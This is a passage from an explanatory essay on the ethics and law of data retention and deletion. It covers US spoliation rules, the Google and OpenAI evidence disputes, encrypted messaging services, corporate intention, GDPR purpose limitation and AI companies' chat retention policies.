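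### Is letting a record expire different from deleting it?

Suppose the police accuse a woman of sending threats from her account on a chat service. A login record would show that somebody in another city was using the account at the time, but the service doesn't have one. An engineer may have deleted it last week, it may have expired under a 30-day schedule, or the service may never have recorded logins. The woman is equally defenceless in all three cases.

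Many philosophers think that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. This doctrine of doing and allowing is separate from double effect, because a person can aim at a death that he only allows. James Rachels used such a case against the doctrine in 1975. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. But both men are so wicked that a smaller difference between them would be hard to notice. The difference seems large where nobody has such an aim. For example, few people think that failing to give to famine relief is as bad as sending poisoned food.

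An engineer who erases the login record to keep it from the woman's lawyer resembles Smith. A colleague who knows that the lawyer has asked for the record, and gladly lets it expire at the end of the 30 days, resembles Jones and seems just as bad. If neither of them has heard of the woman, it is harder to say that either has done anything wrong.

It isn't obvious which of them is merely allowing harm, either. The record protects the woman from somebody else's accusation, so erasing it removes a barrier. McMahan discussed removing barriers in a 1993 article, *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*. In one example, a factory worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into a town's water, then removes the seal a year later. In another, a Dutch boy puts his finger in a leaking dike, but after many hours without help he gives up and leaves. McMahan thinks that the worker kills the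 townspeople while the boy lets people drown, because the seal would have kept working without the worker, but the dike needed the boy's continued effort.

A log is more like the seal, since it costs almost nothing to keep once the service has written it. An engineer who sets a 30-day expiry schedule deletes the records, even though nobody presses a key on the day, just as someone who sets an alarm clock wakes the household. Only the service that never recorded logins has clearly failed to provide protection rather than taken it away.

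Not every service with a deletion schedule is like the worker who poisons a town. His seal endangered nobody, whereas a store of logins puts every user in it at some risk. The townspeople also have a right not to be poisoned, while the woman has no general right to have a chat service store evidence for her. She would have a much better claim if the service had told users that it kept logins for a year to settle disputes, or if her lawyer had asked for the record on day 20. After that request, the service would be making a decision about her, and it could save her record while everyone else's expired on time.

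Never keeping records can also wrong people who need them. A bank that kept no record of deposits, for example, would wrong its customers. A chat service whose messages disappear once read is a harder case, because it protects people confiding in a friend but also a man sending threats to his former girlfriend. The service could let recipients save and report messages, which would give the woman proof without keeping everyone's conversations.

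### How an American court deals with lost evidence

In a lawsuit, each side may hold records that the other side needs. Lawyers call it spoliation when somebody loses or destroys evidence that should have been preserved for a legal case. For electronic records, US federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which a committee of judges and lawyers rewrote in 2015. A judge who follows the rule asks these questions in order:

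1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information, because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable? The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) points out that the rule creates no such duty and relies on the one that already existed in common law.
2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it? The committee wrote in its explanatory note that the rule doesn't call for perfection. A flood in the computer room can destroy files without anybody being at fault.
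3. Is the information gone for good? If the other side can get a lost email from the person who received it, the court does nothing under this rule.
4. Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning that it damaged their case? If so, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting them tell the jury about the loss.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information's use in the lawsuit? Only then may the court presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour.

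The table shows how these questions work together when a firm had a duty to preserve a log and didn't take reasonable steps.

| What happened | The firm was careless | The firm meant to deprive the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A copy turns up | Nothing | Nothing under this rule |
| The log is gone, with no proof of prejudice | Nothing | The severest sanctions are available |
| The log is gone, and this prejudiced the other side | Measures to cure the prejudice | The severest sanctions are available |

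Under Rule 37(e), a court can act only if electronic records are actually lost, and how far it may go depends on the firm's intention. A firm that deletes records to cheat its opponent but forgets about a backup escapes the rule, because the records still exist. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal Judicature, notes that the committee also wanted to stop courts from using their older, unwritten powers to punish the loss of electronic records. But at least one judge has held that those powers still cover a failed attempt to destroy them.

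An earlier version of the rule, quoted by the website e-Discovery Team, protected parties who lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, but it didn't settle what courts should do about carelessness. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), five federal appeals courts had accepted that a jury could, at least in some circumstances, presume that evidence lost through negligence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. A judge in New York gave the best argument for this in 1991. The judge wrote that it makes little difference to the victim whether the other side destroyed the evidence wilfully or carelessly, and that the risk that the evidence was unfavourable should fall on whoever lost it.

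The committee rejected this argument because carelessness tells us nothing about what was in a record. Suppose there was an even chance that a log would have hurt the firm's case. A careless firm loses harmful and helpful logs at the same rate, so the chance is still 50% after the loss. A dishonest firm might destroy 80% of harmful logs but only 10% of helpful ones. The chance that a log it destroyed was harmful is then

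(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%.

The same reasoning explains why the rule requires no separate proof of prejudice once a court has found intent. If a firm destroyed a log to keep it from its opponent, the log would probably have helped the opponent.

Consequentialists can accept all of this, since intention serves here only as evidence about the missing log, but this reasoning doesn't fully explain the rule. A judge who ends a case because one side destroyed evidence is also punishing that side and warning others. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the head of the drafting group as saying they wanted to "deter intentional failure to preserve" electronic records. The judge in New York was also right about the victim. If a careless firm loses the only log that could prove the accused woman's story, the court can tell the jury about the loss, but not what the log would have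 shown.

### Three judges and Google's chats

Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless somebody turned history on. When app developers and others sued Google over its Play Store, it told several hundred employees to preserve evidence but left the automatic deletion running. Each employee had to decide which chats mattered and save them. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence, which closely matched the terms of the rule. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice, because they already had a huge collection of emails and other documents.

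Judge James Donato rejected this defence in March 2023. According to Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store* (2023), he said Google had been free to choose any retention period for its chats before the lawsuit, but "fell strikingly short" of its duties afterwards. At a hearing that January, quoted in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, he had complained that Google never monitored whether employees were saving relevant chats. Some employees had asked colleagues to turn chat history off before discussing sensitive subjects. Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. At the trial that December, he told jurors they could presume the missing chats were unfavourable to Google, but didn't require them to. The jury found for Epic Games, the developer that had taken the case to trial.

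In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. The government had asked him to presume that the chats Google had deleted would have hurt its case. He refused because it wouldn't have changed his decision, and he didn't settle whether Google had the intent that the presumption requires. But he was startled by how hard the company tried not to leave a paper trail, and warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify and save evidence does so "at its own peril".

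Judge Leonie Brinkema followed a similar course in April 2025, in a case about Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence might well deserve sanctions. But she had already found Google liable on the surviving evidence, so she didn't need to presume anything about the missing evidence.

These rulings differ more in what each judge had to decide than in what each thought of Google's intention. Donato had to tell a jury how to treat the missing evidence, so he had to decide whether Google's intention was bad. Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries and had enough documents to rule against Google anyway, so a finding about its intention would not have changed the result. If the surviving evidence had been weaker, they would have had to decide about its intention too.

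Donato's distinction between the periods before and after the lawsuit fits the case of the accused woman. The 24-hour setting was an acceptable default before the lawsuit and a breach of duty after it, although nobody had changed it. Deleting office gossip every night protects employees and harms nobody in particular, but once a lawsuit has begun, the other side has a claim to any relevant records.

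### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT users have the most to lose if OpenAI preserves their conversations for its lawsuit with The New York Times, though they aren't a party to the case. The Times and other news organisations say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them in its answers. Conversation logs could show how often it does so, and only OpenAI has them.

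Law360's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had not told Judge Ona Wang whether it had taken any steps to preserve the conversations it was deleting, or even whether it could. On 13 May 2025 she ordered it to keep all of them. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). This was a reasonable worry. Suppose users delete a tenth of their chats, and that one in 10,000 of the surviving chats repeats an article but one in 1,000 of the deleted ones did. The true rate is then

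0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019,

which is nearly twice the rate that anyone could find by studying the survivors. People who use a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall may well be more likely to delete the evidence.

People also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their debts. OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove a deleted chat within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break this promise. On Scanlon's account, users who had confided in ChatGPT because of the promise could complain about the change in terms, even though the court made it. OpenAI kept the data apart from its other systems and gave access only to a small, audited team.

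A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York signed the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* on 9 October 2025. It ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data, except for conversations from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had listed. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

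In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a different set of conversations, 20 million de-identified chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary chats, business customers' chats and chats that users had deleted, so nobody could use it to answer the question that had prompted the order in May.

In a court filing that month, OpenAI (2025) said the news organisations conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT repeats articles word for word. In December, OpenAI (2025) told the court that disclosing all 20 million was incompatible with the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. But if OpenAI argues that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats articles, the news organisations would have to measure how often it does, which they can't do by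 looking only at conversations in which it did.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI had compared the chats to wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and it kept them in the ordinary course of business. This reasoning works for the 20 million chats, which users had left in their accounts, but it would be less convincing for the chats preserved under the May order, which OpenAI would ordinarily have destroyed at users' request.

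Removing names protects users but can also make the records useless as evidence. OpenAI first supplied the sample with 19 billion redactions, almost 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January 2026. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

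In July the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Their lawyer accused the company of misleading them for two years about its ability to search its data (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued, and went on deleting some after the order of May 2025. They say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats in the sample because it had deleted the originals. Some of the sanctions they want correspond to different parts of Rule 37(e). They ask the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, on the ground that the loss damaged their case. They also think OpenAI meant to deprive them of evidence, so they want her to tell the jury that it deleted billions of logs.

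OpenAI replied in August that its opponents were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has complied with the order to hand over the 20 million chats, and accuses The Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion yet.

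The parties disagree about whether OpenAI could search users' chats for news articles, and the answer matters to users too. The news organisations had asked OpenAI to search each month's conversations for their articles before deleting the rest. OpenAI said that it had no tool for this and that building one would be slow and expensive, but the news organisations say that one of its employees has since testified that it was already running such searches. If they are right, OpenAI could have saved the few relevant chats and deleted the others on time. The order to keep everything would then have been unnecessary, and OpenAI would bear much of the responsibility for the loss of privacy it complained about. If OpenAI is right, keeping everything may have been the only way to save the evidence.

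In a November 2025 letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy "a pretext". Even if it was, a stranger who read a user's chat about a miscarriage would intrude on her just as much, and the judge had to protect her whatever OpenAI's reasons for mentioning her. A sincere concern for users also doesn't restore the evidence the news organisations have lost. OpenAI's intention matters to how severely the court may treat the company, but not to what its users or its opponents are owed.

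### Signal and Phantom Secure

No court order can recover a conversation that a service never stored. Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit, encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded that its developers hand over information about two phone numbers. One number had no account. For the other, the developers could supply only the date the user created the account and the date it last connected to the service.

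Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold modified BlackBerry phones with no camera, microphone or satellite navigation. The phones sent encrypted messages through servers in places such as Panama and Hong Kong, and a subscription cost thousands of dollars a year. The company's head, Vincent Ramos, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a racketeering conspiracy that helped drug traffickers, and an American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

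Signal and Phantom Secure differ in both intention and conduct, although the police can't read the old messages of either service's customers. Ramos told undercover officers posing as traffickers that he had made Phantom Secure's phones for trafficking too. Anybody with a phone number can join Signal, while new customers of Phantom Secure needed an existing customer to vouch for them. When undercover officers said that the police had arrested an associate and asked Phantom Secure to wipe his phone, the company did so. Signal users can set messages to disappear, but they do this themselves, and the company doesn't know who has been arrested.

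We can see what intention adds by changing it while keeping the conduct the same. Suppose a man runs a service identical to Signal, free and open to everyone, but secretly hopes it will benefit drug traffickers most. The dissidents and nurses who use it get the same protection they would get from Signal. McMahan and Scanlon would probably disagree about whether he acts wrongly, but it would be strange to want the service closed because of what he hopes.

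Suppose that somebody runs a company exactly like Phantom Secure out of a sincere belief in privacy. She sells only to people traffickers recommend, and wipes their phones when she hears of an arrest. Even if her motive is admirable, her conduct is wrong, because she knows what her customers are using the phones for and destroys evidence of particular crimes. The same conduct explains most of what seems wrong with Phantom Secure.

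Intention still explains part of the difference in the real cases. It is why Ramos chose those customers, and it helped make him guilty of conspiracy, which requires an agreement to further a crime. Someone who sold one phone to a trafficker without knowing he was one might have helped move the same amount of cocaine without conspiring with anyone.

### Not recording in order not to know

A service that stores nothing learns very little about what its users do, but ignorance isn't always a legal excuse. In 1976 an American appeals court upheld Charles Jewell's conviction for knowingly bringing marijuana into the United States. He had driven a car from Mexico for a stranger who offered him $100, and had noticed an odd compartment in the boot but didn't look inside. It contained 110 pounds of the drug. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness of this kind requires a person to believe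 that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Signal's developers do not seem to meet both conditions, even though some of their many users are certainly committing crimes and they designed the app so that they could never find out which. Jewell was suspicious of one particular car, while the developers have no suspicion about any particular user. They also have a reason for not looking that is unrelated to avoiding guilt, since a system that let them read a trafficker's messages would let them, or a thief, read everybody's. If they could somehow learn of every serious crime without exposing anyone else's conversations, they could accept this knowledge and still provide all the privacy they intended, so their ignorance of crime is a side effect of their plan.

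A different firm might stop recording because it is afraid of what the records would show. Suppose a chat service has received fifty complaints that its chatbot encourages people to starve themselves. Its managers switch off the system that flags dangerous conversations, so that nobody can later prove they knew. They still believe the danger is highly probable, and they have deliberately avoided confirming it. Their decision also makes users less safe, because the engineers can no longer see whether a repair has worked, so even a manager who thought only about results would have reason to condemn it.

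In his 1999 article *Contrived Ignorance*, the legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes foxes from ostriches. The fox intends to do wrong and arranges his ignorance as a defence for later. The ostrich avoids finding out about a difficult choice because she doesn't want to face it. The managers who switched off the flags in order to have an excuse are foxes. An ostrich might run the same service and never open the complaints because they upset her. Luban suggests asking what the ostrich would have done if she had known. If she would have repaired the chatbot at once, she is less like the fox than an ostrich who would have carried on, but the users who starved themselves in the meantime were harmed either way.

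A firm can keep useful records without storing its users' secrets. The service could count the dangerous conversations each week and delete the users' names. It could also keep a full record of its own decisions, including who switched the system off, without exposing any user's private life. Users' privacy can explain why a firm deletes data about users, but not why it deletes the record of its own decisions.

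## Whose intention counts when an organisation decides, and how can it be known?

The managers who switched off the warning system all wanted the same thing, which is rare in retention decisions. Suppose an engineer, a lawyer and a sales director must decide how long their company will keep users' conversations. The engineer wants 30 days, because she finds nearly every fault within a month. The lawyer wants 90, because most complaints arrive within three months. The sales director wants a year, to see how people's questions change with the seasons. They vote on the periods two at a time. Ninety days beats 30 because the sales director prefers the longer period, and it beats a year because the engineer prefers the shorter one.

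The company's intention in keeping conversations for 90 days is hard to identify, since only the lawyer wanted that period. One way to identify it is to divide the period. The engineer, the lawyer and the sales director all have a use for the conversations during the first 30 days. After that, the engineer has no use for them, and the company keeps them for the other two. If it tells users that it keeps conversations for 90 days to trace faults, that explanation is true only for the first 30 days.

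In cases A to D, all the managers in each firm had the same aim, so this problem didn't arise. But suppose five managers vote to keep conversations for 90 days, four to trace faults and one to gain leverage over users. The firm would have made the same decision without him, so his aim doesn't affect whether it stores the conversations. It may still greatly affect what happens to them afterwards, especially if he has access to them.

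### Can a company intend anything?

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies have intentions of their own. He said each company has an "internal decision structure", made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. French imagined three executives voting on whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote. But French thought that if they follow the procedure and their decision carries out company policy, the company joins the cartel for its own reasons. On this view, the company in the example above keeps conversations for whatever reason its policies give, even if the sales director cares only about the seasons.

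*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how far a group's position can differ from what its members think. In one example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard against electrocution. The table applies the same pattern of votes to logs. The three managers have agreed to keep full conversations for 90 days if and only if the faults are serious, the logs would help to find them, and the logs would be safe from thieves.

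| | Are the faults serious? | Would the logs help? | Would they be safe? | Keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sales director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote directly on keeping the logs, they unanimously reject it. If they vote on the three conditions and then apply the rule they agreed on, each condition passes by two votes to one. The company then keeps the logs, although every manager thinks it shouldn't. If they vote on all four questions, the results contradict each other. Voting on the conditions can also overrule a majority that isn't unanimous. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a court that votes on each legal issue would find a defendant liable for breach of contract, although only one of its three judges thinks he is.

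A better voting system would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of members' views, give each member the same weight, treat all the questions alike and always produce a consistent result. The pressure to be consistent also builds up over time. They describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, those votes limit what it can sensibly say. Similarly, a company that has told users its logs are safe and told a regulator it needs them for repairs will find it awkward to conclude that it shouldn't keep them, whatever its managers now think.

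In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that a group that organises itself to keep its judgments consistent can be an agent in its own right. We can't work out such a group's view on a question just by counting its members' views on it.

Other philosophers think that only people have intentions. John Danley objected to French that a company's official structure often doesn't describe how its people really make decisions. Manuel Velasquez argued that an act is intentional only if whoever forms the intention also carries it out with their own body. A company can't do this because it has no body and acts through its employees. On this view, the voting example involves only three people who intended to follow a rule and disliked the result, and "the company's intention" is a convenient name for the rule and the votes.

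The voting example supports List and Pettit, because anyone who looked only for a manager who wanted the logs would miss the reasoning that led the company to keep them. Case C supports their opponents, because no company writes "gain leverage over users" in its retention policy. If a company's policies determine its intention, the managers in C can give the firm an innocent intention while pursuing their own plan. French could reply that a company also has unwritten policies, which we can discover from what it rewards its staff for. But if only a few managers know of the plan and hide it from the board, it seems more accurate to say that they are using the company than that the company is plotting.

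### Records nobody meant to keep

In 2019 an engineer sets up a spare server to receive a copy of every conversation while he tests a new feature. The test ends and he leaves the company, but the server keeps receiving copies. By 2026 it holds seven years of conversations, although the company's policy is to delete them after 90 days.

Nobody intended to keep the conversations. The engineer forgot about the server, and the managers think the conversations are gone. On French's theory, the company didn't intend to keep them either, since its policy was to delete them. So a critic who thinks a retention decision is wrong only if somebody had a bad aim has no grounds to object, even though seven years of conversations are far more dangerous to users than the 90 days in case C.

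What the company knew is a separate question. One employee may know that the server exists, another that conversations go to it, and a third that the company has promised to delete them. Their combined knowledge shows that the company is breaking its promise, but no single employee knows enough to see this. An American appeals court considered a similar problem in 1987, in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court approved a jury instruction to treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew.

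This is reasonable for knowledge, because facts can be combined and the company could have combined them by asking. Aims don't combine in the same way. If the engineer wants to find faults and the sales director wants to study customers, it doesn't follow that the company has an aim that neither of them has.

Once somebody finds the server, neglect is no longer the only reason the records are still there. A manager who leaves it running because deleting them would take a week of work has decided to keep them, and her intention is to avoid that work.

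### A declared purpose instead of a hidden aim

European data protection law lets regulators act without establishing a company's private intentions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a company to declare its purposes for using personal data and keep to them. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) forbids them to keep it in a form that identifies people for longer than those purposes require. Organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply. A regulator could therefore act against the company with the forgotten server without proving that anyone wanted to keep the conversations.

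King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, describe purpose limitation as a rule that companies may use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. The GDPR is more flexible, because it allows a new purpose that is compatible with the old one. Under Article 6(4), a company deciding whether two purposes are compatible must consider:

- any link between the purposes
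- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it is about health
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

A firm that collected conversations to trace faults could probably use them to check that a repair had worked, but it could hardly sell them to an insurer. Training a new model is a harder case. It is somewhat related to the original purpose, since both are meant to improve the service, and removing names would help. But someone who described her illness to a chatbot may not have expected a company to build a product from what she said.

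A company doesn't need to pass this test if people consent to the new purpose, or if it relies on a law that meets certain conditions. If there are safeguards, the GDPR also treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, and allows longer storage of data kept only for these uses. The research exception could be wide, because under the regulation's preamble, scientific research should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. An AI company might therefore argue that training a model qualifies.

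A declared purpose makes it easier to notice when a company departs from what it committed to, but it doesn't show why the company wanted the data. The managers in C could declare that they keep conversations to trace faults, and they would do nothing inconsistent with this until they opened a conversation. Strictly, they break the rule from the first day, because they have an undeclared purpose. But to prove this, a regulator would need evidence of their aims, and such evidence is hard to get, which is a large part of the reason for having declared purposes.

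### What AI companies declare

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied 28 policies and help pages from six American AI developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They found that all six appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats with no fixed limit. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had limits, but every company seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

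The declared reasons were often too vague to rule anything out. Meta said it kept information for as long as it needed it to provide its products, obey the law or "protect our or other's interests". That last purpose seems to allow almost any retention period. OpenAI's practices were spread over at least six documents, which is a problem if a purpose is supposed to be explicit.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, object that users can agree to longer storage without noticing. If a user clicks thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training, even if she has opted out. She probably thinks she is only criticising the answer. Mireshghallah and Li reported that Anthropic kept conversations with such feedback for up to ten years, but Anthropic now gives the period as five. They also complain that automated systems can mark a chat for longer retention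 using criteria users can't see.

A company might cite its purposes to defend keeping the conversations that users rate and not telling users when their chats are flagged. Engineers can't learn from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer that provoked it, and publishing the exact criteria for flagging chats would help people evade them. These are good reasons to keep that answer and withhold the criteria, but weaker reasons to keep a whole conversation when the user was complaining about its last line, or to hide from her that somebody has flagged it.

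### From 30 days to five years

Anthropic had stood out from its competitors by not training on consumers' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. In August 2025 it announced that it would start doing so if users allowed it. It would keep those users' chats for five years, and the chats of users who refused for 30 days, as before. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave two main reasons. The data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning, and it would help Anthropic's safety systems detect scams and abuse and flag fewer harmless conversations. The change covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted ones for future training.

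Anthropic presented the change as a choice, since existing users had to select a setting to continue using the service, while critics called it an opt-out. Both can be right, because a person can be free to choose and still face a default. King and colleagues argue that defaults matter because most people never change them, and that people who accept this one are unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to. Mireshghallah and Li call the change a reversal of Anthropic's "privacy-first stance".

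When the technology site TechCrunch asked Anthropic what had prompted the change, the company referred the reporters to its announcement, and they came up with their own theories (Loizos, 2025, *Anthropic users face a new choice*). King and colleagues describe an obvious commercial motive. Developers have already collected most of the English text on the public web and are competing for more, so their own customers' conversations have become valuable.

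The commercial motive and the declared reasons are compatible. A company can want better models both to help users and to make money, and on the definitions used here these are two motives for the same intention, to train on the chats. Anthropic declared that intention, so its critics' best objection is about consent, and it would still apply if every employee cared only about helping users.

The retention periods support Anthropic's account of its intention. Claude works for people who refuse to let the company train on their chats, so running the service can't require keeping chats for five years. The extra years must serve another purpose, and Anthropic stated one. The 30-day period is less clear than it looks, because it now starts when a user deletes a chat, and Anthropic's current help page gives no fixed period for chats that remain in the user's history.

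### Kentucky's allegation against Character.AI

If a company changes its purpose for data it already holds, users could not have considered the new purpose when deciding what to type. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, the chatbot company whose later bankruptcy put its users' conversations up for sale. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company deceived people by "retroactively repurposing user data" to improve its underlying model without their consent. It also alleges that the company concealed its use of children's data for this purpose.

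Kentucky's complaint also alleges that Character.AI collected and stored children's conversations to train its model. The two allegations are consistent only if they concern different data or different times. If the company planned from the beginning to train on a conversation, it hid its purpose while the child was typing, and didn't repurpose the conversation later. If it thought of training only afterwards, it may have been honest at first and then betrayed its users' trust.

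Kentucky doesn't need to settle this to have a complaint, because users would have been uninformed either way. But to decide which wrong the company committed, a court would need to know when somebody first had the idea. The attorney general may have some evidence of this, because the complaint relies partly on documents that the company handed over in confidence. The state blacked out parts of the public version to protect them.

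### Evidence of what a company wants

Evidence of an aim is strong if a company with a different aim would probably not have produced it. In the invented example below, one firm in ten keeps logs to gain leverage over users and the rest keep them to trace faults. The figures show how much we should change our minds about a firm's aim when we learn what it does.

| What the firm does | Share of honest firms that do it | Share of scheming firms that do it | Chance that a firm that does it is scheming |
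|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an innocent purpose | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Deletes conversations on time | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Locks its managers out of the logs | 60% | 5% | 1% |

The last figure in the bottom row comes from this sum:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.005 / 0.545 ≈ 0.9%.

The firm's published purpose is no evidence of its aim, because schemers publish one too. Deleting on time is slight evidence against a scheme, and a lock is much stronger evidence because it would defeat the scheme. The absence of a lock is weaker evidence for a scheme, since many honest firms never get round to installing one. On these figures, its absence raises the chance of a scheme from 10% to about 21%.

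We can learn more about an organisation's intention from its deletion schedule if we compare the schedule with its declared purpose. In 2025 Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but users could choose three months or 36. If Gemini works well for people who choose three months, the other 15 months of the default must serve some further purpose. That purpose may be innocent, such as letting people look up their old chats.

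Incentives by themselves are poor evidence of intention, because companies with very different policies share them. Anthropic could already have profited from training on consumers' chats in the years when it declined to. An incentive gives investigators a reason to look for a plan, and makes other evidence of a plan easier to believe.

Internal messages can be the best evidence of intention, because people sometimes write down what they want. But it matters who wrote them. A junior salesman who calls the logs a gold mine shows only what he wants, while a director who set the retention period and wrote the same thing the day before the vote has probably revealed why the company keeps them. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also avoid leaving a record, as some at Google did by turning off their chat history. Users almost never see such messages, but a regulator or an opponent in court may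 get them if the company hasn't deleted them.

### When a company's purposes conflict

We can learn more about a company's priorities when its aims conflict. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for business customers in June 2026 to detect misuse. But it also wanted to sell its most capable models to banks, hospitals and law firms, many of which found it difficult to let a supplier hold their data.

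That August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced another approach. Automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stayed on computers the customer controlled or was encrypted with keys only the customer held. OpenAI's staff would learn the type of problem without seeing the text. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its own requirement for eligible customers. It is building a system that lets businesses store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse.

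Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* denies that the 30-day rule "was motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data". Alone, this denial is no better evidence than a published purpose, since a company that did want to train on the data would say the same. The reversal is better evidence. If Anthropic had secretly wanted to train on the logs, the reversal would have meant giving them up, whereas a company that wanted to detect misuse could let customers hold the logs as long as its software could still search them.

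Dropping the requirement doesn't prove that Anthropic had no hidden interest in the data, because the company was also under commercial pressure. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own staff's use of the models. A company with a hidden interest in the data might also have dropped the rule to avoid losing such customers.

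The reversal also raises doubts about whether the original rule was necessary. Anthropic still thinks somebody has to store the requests for a while, but no longer thinks it has to be Anthropic. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention at all. Perhaps the company trusts these customers enough to accept a gap in its monitoring for a few months, in which case the danger from them was never the best reason for storing their data.

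### Why it is easier to audit a lock than an aim

Under the June rules, Anthropic's staff could not read a business customer's stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and every access was recorded in a tamper-proof log. An outside auditor could check these claims by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to open a conversation, then comparing the log with the list of approved reviewers. Another auditor who repeated the tests should get the same results.

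She has no similar test for aims. The managers in A and C would give the same answers in an interview, and their log stores would look identical until somebody opened a conversation. Aims can also change without leaving a trace on any computer. If A's managers got into financial trouble and began to think about blackmail, an auditor who had visited the week before would have found no sign of it, because they had not yet considered it. She might learn of the plan later from a message or a former employee, but she couldn't count on either.

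Auditing access has limits too. The record shows who opened a conversation and when, but a reviewer who looked out of curiosity may leave the same entry as one who was investigating a crime. The company can also change the rules after an audit. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, even for customers it has already approved. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them.

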